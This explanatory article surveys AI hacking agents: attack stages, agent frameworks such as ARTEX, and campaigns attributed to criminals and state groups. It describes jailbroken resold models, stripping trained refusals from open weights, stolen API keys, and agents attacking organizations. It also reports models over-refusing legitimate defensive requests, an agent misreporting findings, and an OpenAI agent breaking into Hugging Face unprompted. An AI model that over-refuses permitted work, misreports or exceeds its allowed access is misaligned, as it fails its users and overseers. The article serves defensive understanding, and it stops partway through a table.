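# AI Hacking Agents for Hire: Threat Models and Proposed Safeguards

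## What is an AI hacking agent, and why is it called dual-use?

An AI hacking agent is an AI model that uses software tools to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A person sets the goal, and the agent plans the steps, carries them out and changes the plan when a step fails. Security teams use these agents to find weaknesses in their own networks before outsiders do, while criminals and intelligence services use them to attack other people's networks. Neither group has to build an agent from scratch, because anyone can rent access to a capable model or download one. The field calls these agents dual-use because both groups often use the same software. Export-control officials apply the term to goods with both civilian and military uses.

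### From looking for a way in to taking the data

An intrusion is entry into a computer system without its owner's permission, and it usually takes several steps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), divides it into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker collects information about the target, such as what software it runs and who works there. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, perhaps by emailing an employee or reaching a service that faces the internet. In the breach stage, the attacker uses the weakness to gain access. The last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", covers everything the attacker does once inside, such as exploring the network, taking over more accounts (especially an administrator's), copying data, redirecting payments or shutting systems down. Capable attackers erase their traces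 before they leave, or leave a way back in that they can sell.

The scheme is ten years old but still applies. According to *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), AI-driven attacks use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but they are faster and hit more organizations at once.

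A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Besides programmers' mistakes, the NCSC counts useful features that attackers can misuse and user errors, such as leaving a default password unchanged. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. People can know about a vulnerability for months before anyone has an exploit for it, and developing one has traditionally taken a lot of skill. A patch is an update that removes the vulnerability.

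A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch, because the software's maker does not know of it or has not fixed it. In 2016 the NCSC reported a market in which zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds. A zero-day loses that value once it becomes public. Other attackers then build reusable attacks from it, and the danger shifts to everyone who is slow to install the patch.

The dual-use problem is older than AI. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Attackers have long used penetration testers' tools, as the NCSC noted, because a tool that scans for known flaws works equally well for both groups.

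### The model and the framework

An AI hacking agent has two main parts. The first is the model, usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. A model alone can explain a vulnerability or write an exploit, but it cannot access a network. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a core component of the agent but not the whole agent.

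The second part is the framework, the software around the model. It stores the goal and sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns the next step, the framework runs it and sends back the result, and the model selects another step. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or gets stuck. CISA uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for software that directs AI agents in this way to test or attack computer systems. Attackers have adopted one such framework, ARTEX.

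A framework can also run several agents at once. ARTEMIS, a research system described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), has a triage module and a supervisor that assigns work to sub-agents. When a scan finds something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately starts a sub-agent to investigate it and continues with the rest of the network. Human testers in the same study followed much the same cycle of scanning and probing, but each person could not pursue several leads at once.

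Automated hacking predates AI agents. In 2016 the US defense research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and exploited vulnerabilities with no human help. But the tools in everyday use still relied on human judgment. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites Nessus, which scans for known vulnerabilities, and Metasploit, which delivers exploits. Both follow predefined signatures and scripts, and a human expert decides what to do with the output. An agent makes many of those decisions itself, which also makes it harder to defend against. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, does the same thing everywhere, so one patch can stop all the copies. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that defenders lose this advantage against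 agents that adapt at each step.

Who can control a model depends largely on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see requests, refuse them or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and run it on their own machines. A framework can work with either type. The maker of an open-weight model may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but cannot see the requests people send it or cut them off. For this reason, Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry more about sophisticated attacks from a model on private infrastructure.

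### The same search, with and without permission

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has an online portal where patients read their test results. The portal has a common flaw: it checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the record on the screen belongs to that visitor. The hospital hires a security firm under a contract that lists the systems the firm may test. The firm's agent maps the portal, studies how it responds, notices the missing check and confirms the flaw on a dummy record that the hospital created for the purpose. The firm reports the flaw, the portal's developer writes a patch, and the agent runs again to check that the patch works.

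An extortionist could use the same agent to map the same portal, find the same missing check and confirm it on a real patient's record. The agent would then copy everybody's records, and the extortionist would demand money from the hospital. Until the confirmation, the two runs could be almost identical. They differ in permission and purpose, which can't be seen in the portal's code or the agent's method.

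An exploit can serve defense as well as attack, although requests that would carry out more of an attack deserve more suspicion. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, grade requests by how much of an attack the answer would carry out. A scan of private code for common flaws contributes little. A scan that also produces an exploit does much of the technical work, and one that goes on to find targets and attack them does nearly all of it. But penetration testers often have to do more than find flaws, since a client may not believe in a flaw, or may not treat it as urgent, until someone shows that it can be exploited. OpenAI lists penetration testing among the higher-risk jobs in which defenders may need to go beyond analysis and prove a flaw exploitable in a controlled environment.

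The wording of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is defense or attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone asking a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. That person may plan to patch the code or to attack whoever runs it, and may not even own it. A single request also shows only one step of what could be a long job.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured the effect of models judging requests by their resemblance to an attack. They used 2,390 requests that students had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and uselessly general answers as refusals. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained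 a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of those that didn't. They most often refused requests for help with system hardening (43.8%), which means closing off weak settings before anyone can use them.

Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6% from students who didn't say so. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with attempts to trick them. This response is clumsy but has some basis, because a liar can make the same claim just as easily. The models in the study (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) all date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the underlying problem remains. A better model can draw more from the rest of the conversation or the code itself, but these don't include the contract that would settle whether the user has permission. Linder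 and colleagues conclude that refusals should depend on the technical content of a request, weighing its potential harm against its value to defenders, and should ignore the user's stated purpose. Their method makes decisions more consistent, but it cannot distinguish the hospital's tester from the extortionist when both ask for the same thing.

### Threat models

Because the tool doesn't show who is using it, people who design safeguards start from the users they are worried about. A threat model describes who might attack, with what means, against whom, and what holds them back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes threat modeling as anticipating how various attackers might use advanced AI to cause harm and mapping the routes they could take. It advises companies to write down their assumptions about attackers'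 skills, tools and resources, then look for bottlenecks, the stages at which an attacker would fail without help.

Closing accounts on a hosted model might stop a novice attacker altogether but barely slow an intelligence service. A novice who rents the model to extort money from small businesses is limited by lack of skill and by the provider, which can refuse requests or close the account. An intelligence service that wants to stay inside a well-defended ministry for a year already has the skill and can run a model on its own computers. It is more likely to be limited by the time of its best staff and the risk of discovery.

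In such an analysis, only uplift matters, meaning what an attacker can do with an AI agent beyond what the same attacker could do without it. An agent that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its output looks alarming. Most AI companies' safety policies concentrate on uplift to people with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although such groups may be capable of the greatest harm. It also says the companies have not agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant", a word several of the policies rely on.

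### Hacking for sale before AI

Long before people could rent an AI agent, they could buy attacks they were unable to carry out themselves. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. For years its developers have leased it to "affiliates", who do the break-ins and hand over a share of the takings. Hackers for hire do the break-in for a client, who names a target, often a business rival or the other side in a lawsuit, and receives the contents of an email account. Commercial spyware companies sell mainly to governments. The best known is Israel's NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, software that secretly takes over a phone. Its customers have used Pegasus against journalists and activists as well as criminals.

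These markets gave hacking ability to many people who lacked it, but they all depended on a limited supply of experts. Someone had to find the zero-days used in the spyware. Ransomware affiliates got the locking software ready-made but still had to break into the victim's network or pay someone who could. A hacker for hire can work on only so many targets in a week, and can turn a client down or talk to the police. Prices reflected these limits, and an expert's week was too expensive to spend on a target with little worth stealing.

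With an AI agent, software does the skilled work of hacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that most stages of an attack, from picking the target to deceiving its staff, used to require skilled people, and expects far more attacks if AI can replace them. A cyberattack can be launched from a laptop, and the paper adds that it needs nothing governments can easily restrict, unlike a biological weapon, which requires a laboratory.

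In the ARTEMIS study, one version of the system cost $18.21 an hour to run and another cost $59, and the cheaper one found a similar number of vulnerabilities. The average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour for a 40-hour week. The comparison is loose, because an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, and the agent's bill covers only the use of the models. Even in December 2025, when the study was published, the cheaper version cost less than a third of the human wage. An agent also needs no recruiting, and its user can start twenty more the same afternoon. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect expert-level operations to become "rentable by the hour" to any attacker.

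Attackers have adopted AI hacking agents, though some people doubted they would. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) sets out the doubters' case that real intrusions demand stealth and discipline, while agents are unpredictable, sometimes expensive and prone to fail at the wrong moment. It replies that phishing kits (ready-made packages for stealing passwords through fake messages and websites) were also unreliable at first, but paid off because their users could try so many victims. Partial automation can be enough to change what an attack costs. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, describes frameworks that link surveying a target, testing it for vulnerabilities and the actions that follow, and that lower the skill an intruder needs. By the end of November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous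 incidents in the United States that involved these frameworks.

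## How do attackers get hold of one?

Attackers can get an agent's two parts, the framework and the model, separately. The framework is often free, but the model needs expensive computers to run. The ways of getting access to a model differ mainly in who pays for those computers and who can monitor the attacker's use.

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Skill needed | What the AI provider can see | Who could cut it off |
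|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account with a hosted model | The provider's normal price | Almost none to sign up, more when an attack goes wrong | Every request, and who is paying | The provider |
| Criminal service that wraps or resells a hosted model | A subscription, such as $50 a week | Almost none | The requests, but under the seller's account | The seller, the provider behind it, or the companies that host the site and process payments |
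| Stolen credentials or computing power | Nothing, or the price of a stolen login | Some to steal them, little to buy them | Requests that seem to come from a real customer | The victim or the provider, once one of them notices |
| Open-weight model with a free framework | Hardware and electricity | Enough to install both | Nothing, if the attacker runs the model | Nobody, unless it runs on a rented server |

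### An ordinary account

The simplest route is to sign up with an AI company, pay the normal price and connect the model to a framework. Some companies also supply their own agent software, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which writes code and runs it on the user's machine. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code for an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports several more criminal operations that relied on it for weeks at a time.

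An agent can cost little to run, as the ARTEMIS study showed, but it is less clear how much skill an attacker needs. CJ Moses, who writes on Amazon's security blog, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the criminal used one AI tool to plan and write code and another to move around inside the networks, but struggled when a plan met resistance and couldn't debug failed attempts. Anyone can open an account with such services, but in this case at least, they did not fully make up for the attacker's lack of skill.

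This route leaves the most evidence. The provider sees the requests, and programs such as Claude Code also log them on the machine where they run. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on many such logs from people misusing AI. But the campaigns that Check Point Research describes lasted for weeks, so either the provider took a long time to notice or the criminals found a way to continue.

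### Services that sell to criminals

Sellers cater to attackers who don't want an account in their own name or can't get the model to do what they want. The most detailed public description of this market is *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, a report by ThreatDown, the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes. ThreatDown sells protection against the threats it describes, and its report reads partly like a sales pitch ("You have six months to prepare"). But its researchers studied the market themselves, and they explain where their evidence comes from.

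Researchers have found that most "criminal AI" products are of three kinds. Some are mainstream models behind the seller's own interface, with a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Others pass requests on to a legitimate service and mark up the price. The rest are scams in which the seller takes the money and disappears. Models that criminals have trained themselves are very rare.

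In June 2026 the researchers examined the websites of four services, WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox, and identified their suppliers from the sites' code and network records. Across the four, the suppliers included Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Google Cloud, as well as web hosting companies and NowPayments, which handles cryptocurrency payments. ThreatDown describes all of them as unwitting.

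The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organization, instead describes WormGPT and a similar product, WolfGPT, as models that their makers deliberately released without guardrails. Both accounts could be true at different times, since sellers reuse well-known names. ThreatDown's evidence is better for the WormGPT on sale in 2026 because it comes from the service itself.

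Attackers can buy these services on the open web rather than the dark web. Google indexes the sellers' sites, which have price lists, login buttons and checkouts like any other software company's. WormGPT markets itself as an "Ethical Hacking AI" for security professionals, and Xanthorox calls itself a development platform. The only price ThreatDown quotes is $50 a week, for a service called GhostGPT. ThreatDown gives no figures for sales or customers, so the size of the market is unknown. It is also unclear how many buyers get a working agent rather than just a chatbot that never refuses.

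A provider that discovers a reseller can close the account and cut off all the reseller's customers at once, at least until the reseller opens another. Identifying those customers is harder, because their requests all arrive under the reseller's name. The reseller could also turn a buyer away, but it has little reason to, since its business is serving people the provider would refuse.

### Stolen accounts and computing power

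Customers identify themselves to a hosted model with a password or, when software makes the requests, with an API key, a long string of characters. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the customer gets the bill. A cloud account login can be just as useful to an attacker, because the large cloud companies offer AI models alongside storage and servers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models through a service called Bedrock and also rents out GPUs, the processors that run AI models.

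The cloud security company Sysdig observed an attack on November 28, 2025, in which an intruder used a victim's GPUs and its access to AI models on Amazon Bedrock. Sysdig's Brucato and Clark (2026) describe in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* how the attacker first went from a foothold to administrator rights in the victim's AWS account. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* adds that the credentials the attacker used were in storage that anyone on the internet could open. A thief who controls GPUs can run an open-weight model on them without any AI company seeing the requests. The victim's bill goes up, but the cloud company can see only that the server is busy.

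Thieves try stolen keys almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment that used fake AWS credentials as bait and raised an alarm when anyone used them. Over six days, one operator working from six rented machines stole 53 sets. Within ten seconds of each theft, before a person could have cancelled them, the operator tried the credentials on the cheapest model in Bedrock, presumably to see whether they worked.

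Attackers can also buy stolen logins. In early 2025, a user of the hacking site BreachForums offered to sell what they claimed were 20 million ChatGPT accounts, though sellers have reason to exaggerate such numbers. The Global Initiative thinks such logins most likely came from malware on users' own computers, not from a breach at OpenAI.

Amazon found attackers using stolen access to AI models to run further attacks, which can include stealing more keys. It runs a worldwide network of decoy systems called MadPot, which look like real targets and record what attackers do to them. Moses writes that between October 3 and November 5, 2026, the decoys received requests from agents running on ARTEX, and that these requests included the agents' working memory of their ongoing campaigns. A framework normally sends that kind of record to its model, so the attackers had probably mistaken the decoys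 for AI services they could use. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) summarizes Amazon's findings, published on November 13, that attackers were using ARTEX to steal keys to AI models and then running their own agents on those keys.

Several other reports fit this pattern. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers using AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, to search for AWS credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity blocked an AI agent that tried to steal its AWS credentials, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials from two other companies. Such credentials give access to much more than AI models, so not every such theft is aimed at getting AI access.

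The scale is uncertain. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that MadPot's decoys recorded a rise of about 800% in attempts to attack AI systems over six months. Decoys are much better at showing what attackers try than how many real companies lost anything, and the numbers can also change when the operator adds decoys or changes how they look.

### A downloaded model and a free framework

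An attacker can avoid using a provider by downloading an open-weight model. Other people can modify the model's files to remove any trained refusals, then share the result. ThreatDown notes that removing refusals takes specialist knowledge, but downloading the modified model does not.

In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Users had downloaded them about 22 million times in 30 days. Most were new. By ThreatDown's monthly figures, publishers added roughly 4,300 of them from July 2025 through June 2026, with 75 in the first month and 611 in the last.

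ThreatDown's numbers show that models without guardrails are easy to get and popular, but they are very weak evidence of how many people use them for attacks. ThreatDown relied on labels that publishers chose themselves, such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", and a model with such a label may still refuse some requests. The download count can also exceed the number of users, since one automated job can fetch the same model many times. Some people want these models for lawful reasons, such as writing violent fiction or doing defensive security work without the kind of refusals that Campbell and colleagues measured. Above all, removing a model's refusals doesn't make it any better at hacking.

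A criminal can pay $50 a week for GhostGPT or run a free model offline. The free model needs a suitable computer and someone able to set it up, and a model small enough for a laptop is likely to be weaker than the commercial one behind a paid service. The choice therefore seems harder than ThreatDown suggests when it says the criminal "has an easy decision". The case for the free model gets stronger as open-weight models improve. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and in May 2026 the company's chief executive expected Chinese models to match it within 6 to 12 months.

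### How ARTEX spread

ARTEX shows how quickly the other half of the agent, the framework, can spread. A developer with the username Autumn-27 published it on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the release to July 2026, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. The developer said it was for authorized security testing within a defined scope. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so users must connect one.

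Attackers were using the tool by August, according to the FBI, and they soon included criminals and state-aligned groups. On October 8 the developer posted a statement saying that malicious actors had abused it, denied responsibility for their crimes and took the code off GitHub.

By then other people had copies. One of them put an English translation on GitHub the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that by November 24 the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, and more than 6,900 forks, which are copies that other users can change. The FBI estimates that the original collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks. A paid edition, ARTEX PRO, also stayed in use. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) mentions one copy with a backdoor, which gives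 whoever planted it hidden access to the computers of people who install it.

The best-known measure of the spread is a count of ARTEX consoles. A console is the web page where an operator gives the agents their goals and follows their progress. Each operator has to host one, and many leave it where anyone on the internet can find it. All versions display the same small icon, so they are easy to recognize. The security company Intezer searched for that icon in data that another company, Validin, had gathered by crawling the internet between June 1 and November 24, 2026. It found 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

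Other companies published lower numbers, mostly because they counted earlier or left out consoles that had gone offline. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, counted 1,465 machines with exposed consoles for Censys, a company that scans the internet. On the same day, November 5, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reported 2,557 systems that had ever hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them still live. The FBI's figure of "over 1,600" is probably Check Point's and not a separate count. Later in the month, the incident-response company Arete was tracking about 4,100 addresses that might host ARTEX, close to the roughly 4,200 that Intezer found online in the last week of its data. The companies used different methods, so this agreement is strong evidence of the rapid growth.

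It is much less clear how many of these consoles belong to attackers. A console shows that somebody installed ARTEX, but not whether that person attacked anyone or had permission to. Penetration testers use it for its supposed purpose. Security researchers install it to learn how to detect it, and they had much more reason to do so once ARTEX was in the news, so some of the growth after October 8 must be theirs. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the copies Censys counted ran alongside other malicious tools. Even those copies may not all belong to attackers, because professional testers use many of the same tools as criminals.

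The total could also be too high or too low. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. This may have happened often, since half of the consoles stayed reachable for no more than about eight days. But scans can't find consoles behind a firewall, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is likely to be significantly higher. Among the consoles whose language Intezer could read, 80% had a Chinese interface and 19% an English one, but this reflects the installed version and may not be the operator's own language.

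The figures show that taking ARTEX down failed to stop its spread, but they don't show that the removal made it spread faster. Reports of its use in serious intrusions were making it famous at the same time, and the fame alone might have produced the same curve. Even a complete removal would have left attackers with alternatives. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) lists four other frameworks that CISA has named: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI.

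### How much of this is renting?

"For hire" suggests a seller who takes money and could refuse. That fits an ordinary account. It also fits a criminal service, although the seller there is unlikely to refuse, and the refusal that matters is the one from the AI company supplying the model. An attacker with stolen access uses a real customer's key and never deals with a seller. The provider can still cancel the key, but first it has to work out that someone other than the customer is using it. An attacker who downloads a model has a copy that nobody can take back.

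ARTEX is free to download, but it sends its requests to outside model providers, which normally charge for them. The FBI says the most common models by far on the attackers' consoles that researchers have examined were Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It explains this by saying that the models are capable and fairly cheap, and that the researchers saw no guardrails at work in this use. Many of these attackers therefore seem to have used a free framework with a rented model, unless they were using somebody else's key.

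Even when the attack software is free and out of anyone's control, there is often a company running the underlying model that could refuse to serve an attacker. A refusal by DeepSeek would be less effective than one by Anthropic or OpenAI, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. Other companies can host the same model, so a customer turned away by one can try another.

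## What have attackers been seen doing with AI agents?

Attackers have used AI agents to extort money, copy bank customers' data and spy on foreign ministries. Anthropic disclosed two early cases in 2025. By autumn 2026, security companies and governments were describing new campaigns almost every week, many of them run with ARTEX. Most of the public record comes from companies, and each company saw only the part of an operation that involved its own products or customers.

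### Two cases from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who worked alone with Claude Code. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The extortionist threatened to publish stolen data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude Code helped with the break-ins, chose which files to copy, studied the victims' finances to work out what they could pay, and drafted the demands.

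In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage operation by a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People picked the targets and stepped in at a few points in each attack, for example to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking into it. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret it had found.

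The estimate of 80 to 90 percent measures only the share of labor done by AI. People still chose the victims and decided how far each attack went, though these decisions took little time. Anthropic could make the estimate only because it had the group's requests. Investigators without them have to infer who did what from the traces they find.

### January to September 2026

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that for most of 2026, the public evidence still consisted mainly of laboratory results and accounts of single intrusions. The criminal who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls was a large exception.

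The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, reported that attackers had moved from early experiments with AI to using it on an "industrial scale". A member of the group wrote in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026) that Google had, for the first time, found a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

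In September Google described attackers who took over a cloud resource and then used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the whole job took less than six hours. People still directed the agents, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* notes that Google had not yet seen agents carry out an entire attack by themselves.

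### The campaigns of October 2026

On October 7, the security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), about an unidentified attacker who stole data from financial institutions. The FBI later said the attacker took the personal information of about 67,000 people and did it for money.

Two weeks later, Microsoft published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). In a supply chain attack, the intruder breaks into a supplier to reach its customers. The supplier here was ConnectWise, which sells software that companies use to manage their computers. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group took over identities that ConnectWise's applications used to log in to customers' cloud systems, and its agents tried to sign in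 to more than 2,250 tenants, which are individual customers' separate areas of a cloud service.

The agents made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). At that rate they could try every tenant once in about 47 seconds. Most of the group's attempts on organizations failed. But *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group gained lasting, high-level access to the cloud systems of "many organizations". In several cases it got privileged access (administrator rights or close to them) less than three hours after first targeting an organization. Its victims since September had included government bodies and defense, finance and energy companies.

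On October 29, CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), about another China-linked group, which it calls Vapor Panda. Over eleven days starting on October 17, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

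This is one of the best-documented cases because the attackers left the server controlling their agents intermittently open to outsiders, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarizes the findings: extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely intrusion at a third, and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. In one part of the campaign, the group targeted 19 American organizations in fields such as semiconductors, nuclear technology and finance.

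Trent writes that a human operator directed the agents, which shared what they learned and changed course when blocked. In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) for planning alone. CrowdStrike doesn't think the group had a new mission. KIberblick's *ARTEX: Spionage mit KI-Agenten auf DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group, which had been spying on governments and think tanks since 2021, probably used ARTEX to gain more footholds in less time.

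Attackers also used Cairn, another framework. The security company Palo Alto Networks described 25 operations that used it, involving at least 19 organizations. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to break into several Asian universities and had apparently found a zero-day in the process, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Google saw Cairn and a similar framework, PentAGI, used against an American aerospace organization and targets across Asia.

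*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency found a similar campaign run through DeepSeek's own agent software. The agency describes six agents. A coordinator assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found vulnerabilities, broke in and maintained access. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours, without human help during the run.

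### Google's unattended attack

On November 16, Google announced what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from end to end. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November attributes the attack to Russian-speaking hackers who had built a system that Google calls "exploit_agent". The system watches for patches to widely used software and compares the code before and after each one to work out what the patch fixed. It then writes an exploit and uses it on systems that don't have the patch yet.

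Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not say how many victims there were or name a group or a state. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian. Such comments are reasonable evidence of who wrote the code but weaker evidence of who used it.

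"Without a human in the loop" describes the intrusion itself, but people still built the system. One of its files contained instructions on where to enter API keys, so somebody had to set it up and supply access to the models. Google placed the threat at "Stage 5" on its own scale. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, describes that stage as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. On December 5 The Hacker News still wrote that people had chosen the targets and overseen the runs in the campaigns documented so far. The accounts conflict less if the system is called "unattended" rather than "autonomous", because the hackers could leave it running but had decided that it should attack.

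In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face without an attacker directing it. This was a failure of OpenAI's control over its own agents, and it provides little evidence of what criminals and spies can do with agents they direct.

### How common are these attacks?

Government warnings are a better guide than individual cases to how often attackers use AI agents, because national agencies hear from victims across many industries. The warnings became more urgent during November, but they contain few numbers.

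On November 3, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The experts' observation and the agency's can both be right. Victims often take weeks to discover an intrusion and longer to report it, so a rise that began in September could easily have been invisible at the start of November.

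The FBI's November 13 alert about ARTEX listed ten affected sectors, including finance, health care and law firms. The agents did especially well against systems that get less attention than an organization's main website, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps.

In the last week of November, Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent had helped with the intrusion, affecting organizations in at least two sectors. The same week, the head of Germany's information security office, Claudia Plattner, warned of an "avalanche" if such attacks stay cheap, and Canada's government said it might take some public web pages offline while it installed patches.

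The "numerous" incidents CISA reported were at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies attackers had breached, and the alert doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) widened the warning from ARTEX to AI attack frameworks in general ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). It described campaigns around the world since at least October and added law enforcement to the list of targets, but it named no victims and gave no count.

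Few hard numbers are available, but Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives one from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is a rise from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's figure covers all unauthorized access. A single intrusion at a shared supplier may also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

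Companies that help victims recover from attacks told Reuters that they had handled 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. These companies benefit from demand for their services, but they see victims who never appear in public reports. Their numbers, too, cover all breaches, not only those involving AI agents.

Many American institutions have recently been breached. Greig names the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, as well as the CIA, the FBI and the courts. Otto writes that the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests, "have all been linked" to AI frameworks. Most of the others are connected to AI agents only because they came to light in the same few weeks, which is not enough reason to add them to the total.

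### Targets and break-ins

The largest numbers in these reports usually describe how many organizations the attackers tried to enter.

| Campaign | Reported by | Aimed at | Broke into |
|---|---|---|---|
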